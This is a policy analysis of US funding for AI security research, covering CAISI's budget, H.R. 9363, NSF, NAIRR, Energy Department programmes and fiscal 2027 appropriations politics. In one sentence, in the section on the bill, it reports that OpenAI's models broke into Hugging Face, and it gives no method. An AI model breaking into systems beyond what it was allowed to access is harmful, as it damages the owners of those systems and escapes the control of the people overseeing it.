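The instructions accompanying the 2026 law, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, required NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, including "up to" $10 million for CAISI. CAISI therefore had no guaranteed minimum. Congress also told NIST to evaluate American and Chinese AI capabilities, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal*. This added to the work without adding to CAISI's money. NIST's supporters could still count the result as a partial victory, because the administration had wanted to cut the agency by $325 million, as MeriTalk reported.

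The House approved that law by 397 votes to 28 and the Senate by 82 to 15. The votes are weak evidence of support for CAISI, since the law also funded NASA, national parks and the Energy Department.

Fiscal 2027 began under stopgap funding, which holds CAISI near its 2026 rate. Any instruction to raise its share would normally appear in the committee reports that accompany the House and Senate bills. The House report, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), is dated 15 May. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still working from a draft bill on 12 November. The introduction to its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports AI research at NIST in general terms but does not specify an amount for CAISI.

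### Why the figures differ

CAISI's 2026 budget is variously given as $10 million, $11 million or $15 million. Congress's instructions set a maximum of $10 million. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, which explains the president's request to Congress, lists an "existing base" of $11 million. NIST does not explain the extra $1 million. It may come from the rest of the agency's AI money, since NIST puts its total for AI in 2026 at $56 million, which is also $1 million above the minimum that Congress set.

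The third figure comes from Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which adds half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. The loan is from the Technology Modernization Fund, which helps government agencies improve their computer systems, and CAISI may have to repay it out of later budgets.

The two figures for 2027 are easier to reconcile. NIST wants its total for AI to rise by $17 million, from $56 million to $73 million. Its budget submission divides the increase into $0.947 million for inflation and $16.053 million for new work at CAISI. Adding the $16.053 million to the $11 million base gives about $27 million. In their June slides, Gates and Szakal appear to have added the whole $17 million, which gives $28 million. The inflation money is meant for all of NIST's AI work, so $27 million is the better estimate for CAISI.

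### A small office in a shrinking research budget

The Senate Appropriations Committee promoted the 2026 law as a $1.847 billion investment in NIST. That was a 60% increase, but most of the new money went to projects chosen by individual members of Congress.

| Millions of dollars | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 request | 2027 House bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST total | 1,157.0 | 1,847.1 | 854.0 | 1,299.8 |
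| Projects chosen by members of Congress | 0 | 663.2 | 0 | 274.6 |
| NIST laboratory programmes | 857.2 | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 |
| All NIST work on AI | 51 | 56 | 73 | No separate figure |
| CAISI | 10 | 10 or 11 | 27 or 28 | No separate figure |

(The table leaves out smaller accounts, such as help for manufacturers and building repairs. The last column follows NIST's June comparison, which gives only whole accounts for the House bill.)

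Excluding the members' projects, NIST's total rose by 2.3% in 2026, but the money for its own laboratories fell by 1.6%. The projects received about 66 times as much as CAISI. According to Federal Budget IQ, members can direct this money only to nonprofits whose work is clearly linked to the agency's mission. A university laboratory for testing AI would seem to qualify, so a member might be able to fund AI security research this way without increasing CAISI's funding.

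AI is the only part of NIST that the administration wants to expand in 2027. Its budget request would cut basic measurement research by $52.9 million, quantum technology by $29.5 million, biotechnology by $20.4 million, and cybersecurity and privacy by $4.5 million. Some of those cuts could weaken the AI work they help to fund. For example, CAISI tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon, and NIST's biologists are an obvious source of advice. The request keeps the same number of biotechnology posts but leaves less money for contracts, grants and equipment.

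The House bill would give NIST's laboratories $725 million, which is $119 million less than in 2026 and slightly less than the administration requested, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats. If CAISI got its full $27 million out of that total, other research would have to be cut by at least as much as the administration proposed.

NIST has also been slow to spend the AI money it already has. In 2025 it committed $38.2 million of the $51 million provided for AI, about 75%. It planned to commit $70 million in 2026, more than that year's appropriation, by using money left over from earlier years. These figures cover all of NIST's AI work and may reflect late budgets or slow hiring, but they suggest that a larger appropriation would not immediately lead to more testing.

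### The campaigns for more money

In April 2024, more than 80 companies, universities and nonprofits asked Congress to give NIST the additional $48 million it had requested for AI. The Federation of American Scientists (2024), which helped lead the campaign, lists OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Hugging Face among them. Groups that often criticize technology companies, such as Public Citizen and the American Civil Liberties Union, also joined. A coalition this broad is easier to build around testing and standards than around regulation, because companies can use the results and critics can hope the results will lead to rules.

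By January 2025, more than 90 groups supported the request, according to Robusto. He argues that NIST does shared work that no single company has the incentive or position to do alone, such as developing ways to measure AI models. His main historical example is the internet, which grew out of research funded by DARPA and NSF.

The comparison with the internet has an important weakness. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, points out that private companies have dominated recent AI development, unlike that of the early internet. DARPA was building something that hardly existed outside government, whereas CAISI has to keep up with products companies already sell, so it needs the companies' cooperation as well as money.

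The campaign continued in 2026 with far fewer signatories. On 21 April, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organizations asked House appropriators to go above the existing $55 million for AI and $10 million for CAISI, but did not name a sum. No frontier company signed, although OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon had all done so in 2024.

That may mean companies had lost interest, or only that the organizers had asked fewer of them. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, signed in 2024 but not in 2026. It later endorsed the bill to make CAISI permanent, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9363, AI Security and Innovation Act*, so at least some of the industry's support had moved to the bill.

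### H.R. 9363

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored the bill. It would write the office into law, rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorize $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, or $120 million in total. The House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026.

Obernolte himself called the $20 million "insufficient", according to Roll Call. He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly how much the office would need. He also offered and withdrew an amendment to remove the bill's limit on how many "critical technical experts" the office could hire. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher sum but did not want it to endanger the bill. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat, said she would have voted for the $100 million amendment.

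Transformer gives a different reason the sum stayed at $20 million. Citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks, it reports that a House rule stopped larger amendments before anyone could formally introduce them, because the bill had already reached a limit set by the appropriations committee. The accounts may be compatible, since Obernolte could have offered his amendment to argue publicly for more money, knowing the committee could not adopt it. Babin's caution would also make sense if a higher figure could block the bill.

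The bill's $20 million limit is less than the $27 million the administration requested for the first year. Congress could appropriate the larger sum by waiving its own rules, but a member who opposed the increase could cite the limit. Although the bill is meant to strengthen CAISI, the limit could therefore make the administration's plan harder to fund.

On 22 July, the day after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Obernolte asked Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, whether CAISI had enough resources. Kratsios replied that it "can certainly benefit from more", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. His answer supported the administration's existing request, but he did not endorse Obernolte's $100 million estimate.

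The full House appears not to have voted on the bill since then. If it does not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### What more money would buy

NIST would spend about $11 million of the increase on rapid tests of American and foreign AI systems. Another $5 million would pay for research and published evaluations of the most capable models. The plan would create 34 posts, including five for scientists who evaluate AI and two for senior specialists in offensive hacking. NIST expects filling them to take time, so it budgets for the equivalent of 25 full-time staff for the year.

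| Part of the increase | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Salaries and benefits | 5.1 |
| Research and development contracts | 3.0 |
| Other services from outside the government | 2.1 |
| Communications and utilities | 1.9 |
| Equipment | 1.8 |
| Everything else | 2.1 |

Pay is the hardest limit to remove. All but three of the new posts pay either $143,913 or $169,279, and AI companies offer good researchers far more. Kratsios told the committee that he wanted to attract talented people for "tours of duty", meaning a few years in government before they return to better-paid jobs. A bigger budget lets CAISI hire more people, but federal pay rules limit what it can offer each of them. The special hiring rules in H.R. 9363 could therefore matter as much as the money the bill authorizes.

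The $1.8 million for equipment would buy 36 advanced processors at the $50,000 each assumed earlier. The FAS plan for a larger centre was based on at least 128. CAISI can run many tests on a company's computers, but it needs its own machines to examine model weights without the company watching.

NIST officially measures success by the number of reports CAISI publishes on frontier systems. It promises eight reports in 2027 with the $16 million increase and four without it, rising to twelve and five respectively by 2031. The four extra reports in 2027 would work out at $4 million each, which would be poor value if the money bought nothing else, but the count leaves out much of what CAISI does. Most of the benefit of testing an unreleased model may come from a private warning that leads the company to fix it, which would not appear in a published report.

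### The UK institute

The UK's AI Security Institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer. That implies a UK budget of a little under $90 million if CAISI has $15 million this year, or a little under $60 million if only CAISI's $10 million appropriation is counted.

The budgets also pay for different things. The UK institute helps to fund alignment research through the Alignment Project, whereas in the US such grants would normally come from NSF or DARPA. The UK institute therefore probably does less than six times as much testing as the US centre. On Transformer's ratios, it has up to twice as much money per employee, which it could spend on computing, higher pay or grants.

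Transformer adds that OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents for some of their 2026 models credited the UK institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. That is some evidence that the UK gets more from its larger budget. But CAISI may have reported problems privately or in classified settings, and companies decide which findings to include in their documents.

### A director removed and reports withheld

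In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns was a respected researcher who had worked at Anthropic. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility towards that company but cites no official reason. Chris Fall now leads the office.

In May the Commerce Department removed without explanation a section of its website about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. Transformer gives no official reason for that decision either. Officials can have good reasons to delay a report, for example if it describes a flaw attackers could still exploit. A general halt is harder to justify, because it also covers findings that are harmless or that might embarrass the government or a company.

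The halt also conflicts with the administration's budget request, in which NIST asked Congress for money to publish more evaluations and proposed to judge the spending by how many it published. If the halt continues, CAISI could receive the full $27 million and do all the tests but still miss its target of publishing eight reports.

These decisions cost almost nothing, but they may have harmed CAISI more than another year at $10 million would. A researcher might leave a well-paid job for important public work at a lower salary, but would be less likely to join an office whose last director lasted four days and whose work may never be published.

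### Would authority matter more than money?

CAISI has no legal power to make a company submit a model, fix a fault or delay a release, and other parts of the government do not have to follow its advice. Transformer's best example is the decision to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, imposed export controls on them. CAISI seems to have tested the model involved only days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what it could do. But according to Transformer, the outcome depended mainly on a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

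In that case CAISI had access to the model and people able to assess it, so a larger budget would probably not have changed the decision. Transformer relies partly on unnamed sources for its account, and its main funder, Coefficient Giving, has taken an interest in CAISI's future. Still, the removal of Burns and the halt to publication support the general point that officials can ignore or silence an office even if it is large.

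"Authority" could mean legal power over companies or influence within the government. The UK institute has no direct regulatory powers, but it works closely with the country's cyber defence agency, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister. Its example suggests that an office can achieve a lot through influence alone. Money and influence may also reinforce each other, since ministers have more reason to consult an institute that keeps finding serious problems.

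The president could give CAISI more influence without new legislation. Egan and colleagues recommend funding it properly and making it the lead agency on AI risks. They also want the White House to prepare a plan for compulsory testing and information sharing, because they expect voluntary arrangements to weaken as companies have more to lose by being open. For example, a bad test result would hurt a company about to sell shares to the public more than it would hurt a start-up.

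Congress has considered stronger legal powers for CAISI only in outline. H.R. 9363 would give CAISI a permanent legal basis for roughly the work it does now, which would make the office harder for a president to abolish. The bill would also require a study of whether to move CAISI out of NIST and give it more authority. A broader draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would have CAISI license independent auditors. Frontier companies would have to hire an auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. According to Transformer, that draft has little chance of passing in this Congress, mainly because most Democrats object to how far it would override state AI laws.

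Giving CAISI more authority without enough staff would delay model releases. Suppose the law required CAISI to test every frontier model before release, and each test took four specialists three weeks. With 12 specialists, CAISI could test three models at a time. If five companies each submitted a model in the same week, two would wait three weeks for testing to start. Those companies would complain to the White House, and CAISI would face pressure to approve models after a quick look. Compulsory testing therefore needs more money than voluntary testing, because CAISI could no longer choose how many models to test.

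### The case for a small office

Some arguments for keeping CAISI small come from people who want it to grow. Obernolte admits that nobody knows how much money it needs. A tenfold increase would also be hard to spend well while the office struggles to recruit. A smaller increase would let Congress see whether CAISI could fill 34 posts before paying for several hundred.

A small, voluntary office may also find it easier to keep companies' trust. NIST has long relied on good relations with industry, and companies may share more with scientists who cannot punish them. If CAISI became a powerful regulator, company lawyers might insist on checking every answer. This argument supports keeping voluntary research separate from enforcement, but it is a weaker argument for keeping the research budget at $10 million, since companies have no obvious reason to distrust an office for having more scientists.

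Licensed private auditors could carry out routine tests, and the Energy Department could take on classified ones. According to Transformer, some members of Congress have discussed moving CAISI to the Energy, State or Defense Department, because the Commerce Department's aim of promoting business can conflict with safety. But dividing the work could waste money if several agencies build similar tests, and a department that uses AI itself, such as Defense, would have reasons to play down bad results.

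The most serious argument for a small office is that politicians might ask a larger one to test AI models for political values. NIST describes its $5 million for published evaluations as promoting AI that "protects free speech and American values". The definition of American values could change with each president, while a test of whether a model helps people build a chemical weapon has a fairly clear goal. Congress could reduce this risk by funding only the security tests, which account for most of the increase, and requiring CAISI to publish its methods.

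## How have other research budgets and bills on AI security fared?

The White House has listed AI security research as a priority at least three times since July 2025, but it has announced almost no money specifically for it. NSF has so far avoided a proposed cut of more than half, though its published totals do not show how much it spends on AI security. In September 2026, House members proposed $100 million for AI tools and technical help to defend infrastructure. Their bill would only authorize the money, and none of it would go to research. By the start of December, Congress had completed none of the regular spending bills for fiscal 2027.

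### The AI Action Plan

In July 2025 the Trump administration published America's AI Action Plan, which contains 103 recommendations for federal agencies. The plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), says that the inner workings of the most advanced systems are "poorly understood" and that this makes them hard to use where lives are at stake. It therefore calls for breakthroughs in interpretability, control and robustness, the three areas that AI Forge now covers.

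The plan is not a law, and it set no dollar amounts for the commitments in the table. Agencies had to find the money in their own budgets or ask Congress for it.

| Commitment in July 2025 | What followed | Money announced |
|---|---|---|
| **Interpretability, control and robustness** | | |
| A research programme led by DARPA, with CAISI and NSF | AI Forge, announced in June 2026 | No sum given at the launch |
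| Priority in a new national plan for AI research | The White House does not appear to have published the plan | None |
| A hackathon in which academics test AI systems for flaws | No public result found | None |
| **Evaluation** | | |
| Better methods for measuring AI, and places to test it | CAISI evaluated several models; NSF funded test sites for farming, transport and other uses | CAISI has about $10 million a year; no total for the test sites |
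| **Secure systems** | | |
| Standards for high-security AI data centres | A first NIST draft on threats to AI data centres; a presidential order for a plan on high-security computing | None |
| A centre for sharing warnings about threats to AI (AI-ISAC) | No public result found | None |
| AI added to the government's plans for responding to cyber incidents | No public result found | None |

Most of the results come from the Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), which reviewed progress up to 27 August 2026. It counts seven of the 103 recommendations as complete, 54 as partly carried out and nine as in progress. Public information was not enough to verify the other 33. The written review does not mention the hackathon, the warning centre or the incident plans, though agencies may have done some of this work without announcing it.

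The overall count is a poor guide to security research because it gives every recommendation equal weight, whether for an apprenticeship website or a programme to find out how AI models reach decisions. The Wilson Center found that departments did best on recommendations they could satisfy by issuing a document, and less well on those that depended on appropriations or construction. The security commitments fit that pattern, having produced a draft, a presidential memorandum and a list of research challenges that DARPA describes as "underfunded and under-explored".

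Evaluation has made the most progress. CAISI published assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 and, with the UK's AI Security Institute, a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's hacking abilities. All three models are Chinese, so the reports provide little information about the systems most Americans use. The Wilson Center found no public evidence of how agencies use the results when they buy AI or protect infrastructure.

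The administration repeated its research priorities in two later documents. In September 2025 the White House budget director and science adviser told agencies to focus their research money on a few fields. The AI priorities included "interpretability, controllability, and steerability" as well as robustness and security, according to Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025). In August 2026 a White House technology strategy listed nearly the same items as critical technologies, according to The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list*.

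The 2025 memo should have carried more weight than the strategy, because the budget director's office decides what the president requests from Congress. But about six months after the memo, the president proposed cutting NSF's total AI funding.

### The National Science Foundation

The president's fiscal 2027 request for NSF was less than half of what the agency received in 2026. The table draws on the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), COSSA's *Analysis of the FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Bill* (2026) and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*.

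| Stage | NSF total | Change from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 appropriation | $8.75 billion | – |
| 2027 authorization, set by a 2022 law | $18.9 billion | +116% |
| 2027 president's request | $3.96 billion | −55% |
| 2027 House bill | $7.0 billion | −20% |
| 2027 Senate draft, November 2026 | $8.8 billion | About level |

NSF's budget shows how far appropriations can fall short of authorizations. In 2022 Congress authorized $18.9 billion for the agency in 2027, but even the Senate draft would provide less than half of that.

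The president's request has been a poor predictor of what NSF receives. For 2026 he asked for about $3.9 billion, and Congress provided $8.75 billion. Congress also barred NSF from cutting any research directorate's budget by more than 5%, according to a summary by the University of Colorado. The House bill for 2027 moves partway towards the president's position. The appropriations committee approved it by only 32 votes to 28 (AERA's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF* (2026)).

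These budgets don't show how much of NSF's money goes to AI security. The 2027 request includes $655.2 million for AI but doesn't list security separately. That total is not a firm upper limit, because NSF might count a project on tamper-resistant chips as hardware research. The Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, at its planned $10 million a year, would have been about 1.5% of the AI total. Other grants must also touch on AI security, so the true share is probably higher. A 5% share would be about $33 million a year, and a 10% share about $66 million.

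A smaller NSF would probably fund less AI security research even if officials favoured the subject. The agency estimates that the budget request would cut the share of competitive proposals it funds from 18% to 7%. Many of the rejected projects would be good ones. According to the House Science Committee, NSF's director testified in 2021, when budgets were less tight, that the agency was funding only half of what it could have funded.

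A cut would also conflict with the Action Plan, which gives NSF a role in AI Forge, test sites and shared computing. A contributor to Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration’s AI Action Plan* argued that gutting the agency undermines the strategy. There is still little direct evidence of harm to AI research. Liu (2026), in *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*, quotes a researcher at the University of North Carolina whose department limited how many graduate researchers it took on because it lacked money, but the department began doing this in 2024, before the proposed cuts.

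The House committee wants NSF to prioritize AI and quantum computing, which could protect AI security from the worst of a cut. But the instructions quoted by COSSA, which represents social scientists, concern advancing AI and working with companies, and encourage research on AI's effects on society. The quoted passages don't mention making AI secure.

An appropriation does not guarantee that researchers receive the money. Kovac (2026) reports in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that in July 2026 members of Congress asked Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, about nearly $1 billion in NSF grants that had been held up. He replied that he did not know the details and that NSF must be "more deliberative".

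The White House budget office also wants political appointees, not scientific reviewers, to make the final choice of projects. The current stopgap law blocks that change. The Senate's 2027 bills do not, but the committee's Republican chair, Susan Collins, and its senior Democrat, Patty Murray, have called keeping the block a top priority, according to *The Topline* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe. The change could help AI security if appointees followed the administration's list of priorities, but it could also let them reject a project because its findings might embarrass a favoured company.

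### Shared computing for researchers

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers and students access to computers, data and AI models. NSF runs it with contributions from 13 federal agencies and 28 private organizations. It has supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students, according to the Wilson Center.

Congress provided $30 million for NAIRR in 2026. MacKenzie, in *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs*, welcomed the money on behalf of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had campaigned for it. At the $50,000 per advanced processor assumed earlier, $30 million would buy 600 processors, about one for each team, with nothing left for electricity or staff. NAIRR therefore depends heavily on contributions from companies and other agencies.

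NAIRR could ease one of the shortages that hold back academic work on AI security, since a university team could use its computing time to look for hidden triggers in open-weight models. But NAIRR serves every field that uses AI, so that team competes for time with teams studying proteins or weather. No known share of the $30 million is reserved for security.

NAIRR also lacks a permanent basis in law. A bipartisan House task force recommended one in December 2024. At a hearing in January 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte promoted his CREATE AI Act, which would provide that legal basis (Lima-Strong (2026), in *Transcript*). The bill would not itself pay for any computers.

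### The Energy Department

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025. The Energy Department is to connect government supercomputers, laboratories and scientific data through a single AI platform, aiming to double the productivity of American research within a decade. The government pledged more than $5 billion in July 2026, but according to Kovac, Kratsios said the money would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies, and that total federal research funding would fall in 2027.

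The table compares the main sums for AI research and adoption with those for AI security. Some rows may overlap.

| Programme | Sum | Type of money | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission | More than $5 billion | Pledge, drawn from several agencies | Using AI in science |
| NSF cloud laboratories | $380 million | Announced investment | Automated experiments |
| Energy Department call for projects, March 2026 | $293 million | Competitive awards | AI for more than 20 scientific and technical problems |
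| Energy Department data | $150 million | Provided by a 2025 law | Preparing scientific data for AI |
| National Nuclear Security Administration | $115 million | Provided by the same law | Using AI in national security work |
| NAIRR | $30 million | 2026 appropriation | Computing for all kinds of AI research |
| CAISI | Up to $10 million | 2026 appropriation | Testing AI models |
| AI Forge | None announced | – | AI security research |

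The largest sums are for using AI rather than securing it. The Energy Department's March call alone equals about 29 years of CAISI's appropriation. The larger programmes may include some security work, since a platform that handles sensitive government data needs good protection. The table also leaves out classified spending, which could be substantial. It shows where the public money is going, but it cannot be used to calculate a reliable ratio of capability to security spending.

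The department's cybersecurity office, which helps protect the energy system, illustrates how AI can take money from security. The office received about $200 million in 2025 and $190 million in 2026. The administration requested about $160 million for 2027, a cut of 16%. (MeriTalk prints these sums as thousands of dollars, which appears to be a mistake.)

Within the smaller budget, the office would move research from what its proposal calls "more traditional cybersecurity" to "focused research on AI dominance". One project would develop AI tools to keep energy systems running during an attack. Such tools could be valuable, but operators would also have to protect them from tampering. A grid operator with old, unpatched equipment may gain more from traditional security.

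### Bills and initiatives in 2026

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced the AI Cyber Defense Act in September 2026 after a series of cyberattacks on water facilities. It has Republican and Democratic co-sponsors. The bill would have CISA give operators of essential services free access to frontier AI models, along with technical help (Starks, 2026, *After water attacks, Capitol Hill offers its own proposal*). Nonprofit, publicly owned, rural and small operators would have priority.

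The bill would authorize $100 million from 2027 to 2031. Spread evenly, that is $20 million a year, or $20,000 a year for each of 1,000 utilities. That amount could pay for a useful search for security flaws at a small water company, but the company would still need someone to fix them.

Gottheimer's bill could help infrastructure operators adopt existing tools, which many were slow to do after DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge. It would not fund research into making AI itself secure. A White House pilot scheme in Texas relies on companies to volunteer similar services and has no significant budget of its own. The bill would improve on that only if appropriators funded it, and the administration has been cutting CISA.

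The annual defence bill is more likely to become law, but it too authorizes spending without providing the money. In November, the most prominent AI proposals for the bill were to tighten controls on sales of advanced chips to China. They had support from members of both parties, including the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries (Lau and colleagues). Export controls may slow a rival's AI development, but they don't produce research on how to protect a model from theft or make it reliable. The bill was still pending on 3 December, so negotiators could yet add or remove research provisions.

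The White House Accord of September 2026 is a voluntary agreement between the president and leading technology companies. It may change how companies manage risk, but it cannot authorize or appropriate federal money.

In November, House members started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, led by Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran. It has more than two dozen members. Its members plan to help write bills and to investigate quickly when an AI system fails or an attacker compromises it. After an incident like the Hugging Face intrusion, they could use their contacts in companies and intelligence agencies to brief the rest of Congress within days. A caucus has no budget and cannot send a bill to the House floor, so its influence on research money will depend on persuading appropriators.

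### Fiscal 2027 and the new majorities

President Trump signed the current stopgap spending bill on 2 September, and it runs out on 11 December, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican appropriator who helped write the Senate's $32 billion AI roadmap in 2024, told reporters that he expected another stopgap until "sometime in February or March" (Trapnell).

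The negotiators are divided over issues other than AI research. Some Democrats want any funding deal to restrict money for the war with Iran, and the parties are hundreds of billions of dollars apart on total spending, according to Steptoe. The White House has requested exceptions that include $5 billion for missile defence, more than $21 billion for submarines, and money for NASA's Moon programme. It also wants a provision on hemp products, to which a Republican senator has objected (CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*). News reports on the White House's requests do not mention AI security research.

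Under another stopgap, NSF would keep spending at roughly its 2026 rate, which is better for the agency than the House bill. But a new AI security programme could not usually start until the stopgap ended. If the stopgap ran to 31 March, as the White House has suggested, half of the fiscal year would be over by then.

Democrats won both chambers in the November election and take control on 3 January 2027. They will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will still need a few Republican votes, and the president can veto what they pass.

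Democratic appropriators disagree about how to use the remaining weeks. Murray wants to extend all funding into early 2027, when her party will have more influence over the final bills. Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House committee, wants to pass the least controversial full-year bills now and extend funding for the rest. Murray's approach could help NSF, because a Democratic House would have less reason to insist on the current House bill's 20% cut. But a longer delay would leave less time to start anything new.

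The incoming majorities have made few specific promises about AI security research. Murray's commitment on NSF grants would protect how scientists are chosen, and the Senate bills contain terms that universities want on overhead costs, but neither sets aside money for AI security. On 12 November, Jeffries, who is in line to become speaker, listed his goals as reversing cuts to health coverage for low-income Americans, stopping tariffs and extending health insurance subsidies, according to The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026).

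Democrats have been much clearer about investigations. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats plan to investigate AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents, the administration's chip exports and its ties to Nvidia. Hearings could strengthen the case for research by revealing failures that companies had kept private, but they could also take up time and attention that members might otherwise spend on a research bill.

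### Why proposals stall

Tight limits on total spending explain NSF's difficulties better than they explain the lack of an AI security programme. The House bill that funds NSF, NIST and several other agencies totals $77.3 billion, $670 million less than in 2026, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill*. The Senate draft totals $81.1 billion, and almost half of the $3.8 billion difference is money for NSF. But a new $100 million AI security programme would take up only about 0.13% of the House bill, and Congress has chosen to fund other things, including $663 million for members' own projects at NIST in 2026.

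The division of Congress into committees makes this easier to overlook, because the money is split among four spending bills and no group of appropriators sees or defends a total for AI security. Jeffries has considered a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against it to protect their own jurisdiction. Chris Van Hollen, who supported a joint House and Senate committee on AI, lost the 1 December contest to lead Senate Democrats to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a public position on the idea.

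Still, the Genesis Mission draws on several agencies and has a much larger budget than any research programme proposed for AI security. It is backed by a presidential order and has a named director. A determined president can therefore overcome the boundaries between agencies. A single committee could also approve a modest programme, since the same spending bill funds NSF and NIST.

Disputes over state AI laws have done more damage to broad AI legislation. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the bill she introduced with Obernolte so that it would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and she may go ahead without him. Research provisions in such a bill can fail because of a disagreement unrelated to research. H.R. 9363, the narrower bill to make CAISI permanent, passed its committee unanimously.

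The dispute over state AI laws can also directly affect research funding. The Action Plan directs agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funds and to limit funding where those rules might make it less effective. In December 2025 a presidential order linked a review of state AI laws to federal grants. A university in a state with strict AI laws could therefore lose a security grant. But Congress can pass an ordinary appropriation for NSF or NIST without settling the dispute, so the dispute cannot explain why those budgets contain so little for AI security.

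Competition with China more strongly influences what kind of AI work gets funded. Darío Gil, the Energy Department official who leads the Genesis Mission, told an audience in April 2026 that time was the one luxury the country did not have. Liu reports that Gil presented the mission as a way to stay ahead of China. People who see AI as a race tend to value faster supercomputers over slower, more careful testing.

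Rivalry with China could also justify spending on security, because a stolen model helps the thief catch up. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist quoted by Liu, thinks the advantage will go to the country that spreads AI most effectively through its economy, not simply to the one with the best models. If he is right, reliability matters a great deal, because hospitals and factories will be slow to adopt systems they can't trust. Competition with China therefore explains the spending pattern only when combined with a belief that speed matters most.

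Distrust of the word "safety" probably explains less than it did in 2025. The administration has adopted much of the technical agenda under other names, and its priority lists include understanding and controlling AI models. A Republican helps lead a House caucus with "Safety" in its name. The distrust may still affect which institutions officials are willing to strengthen, which is consistent with the White House's treatment of CAISI. But distrust does not explain why AI Forge, which the administration designed itself, had no announced budget.

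Voters have given Congress little reason to change its budget priorities. Large majorities favour rules and safety tests, but fewer than half of respondents in the Wisconsin survey supported federal spending on AI research. Politicians can respond to the support for rules and tests with hearings and demands for disclosure, which cost little and attract attention. A research grant may take years to produce anything voters notice.

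Small research projects get money when a member of Congress can take credit for them at home. In the 2026 spending law, Colorado's two senators secured $788,000 for a quantum technology laboratory at the University of Colorado Denver, according to the University of Colorado. The money will buy equipment to train students for jobs in the industry. An AI security laboratory could offer a senator similar benefits, and several universities could host one. Individual members have a less clear reason to fight for a national programme that awards grants across the country on scientific merit.
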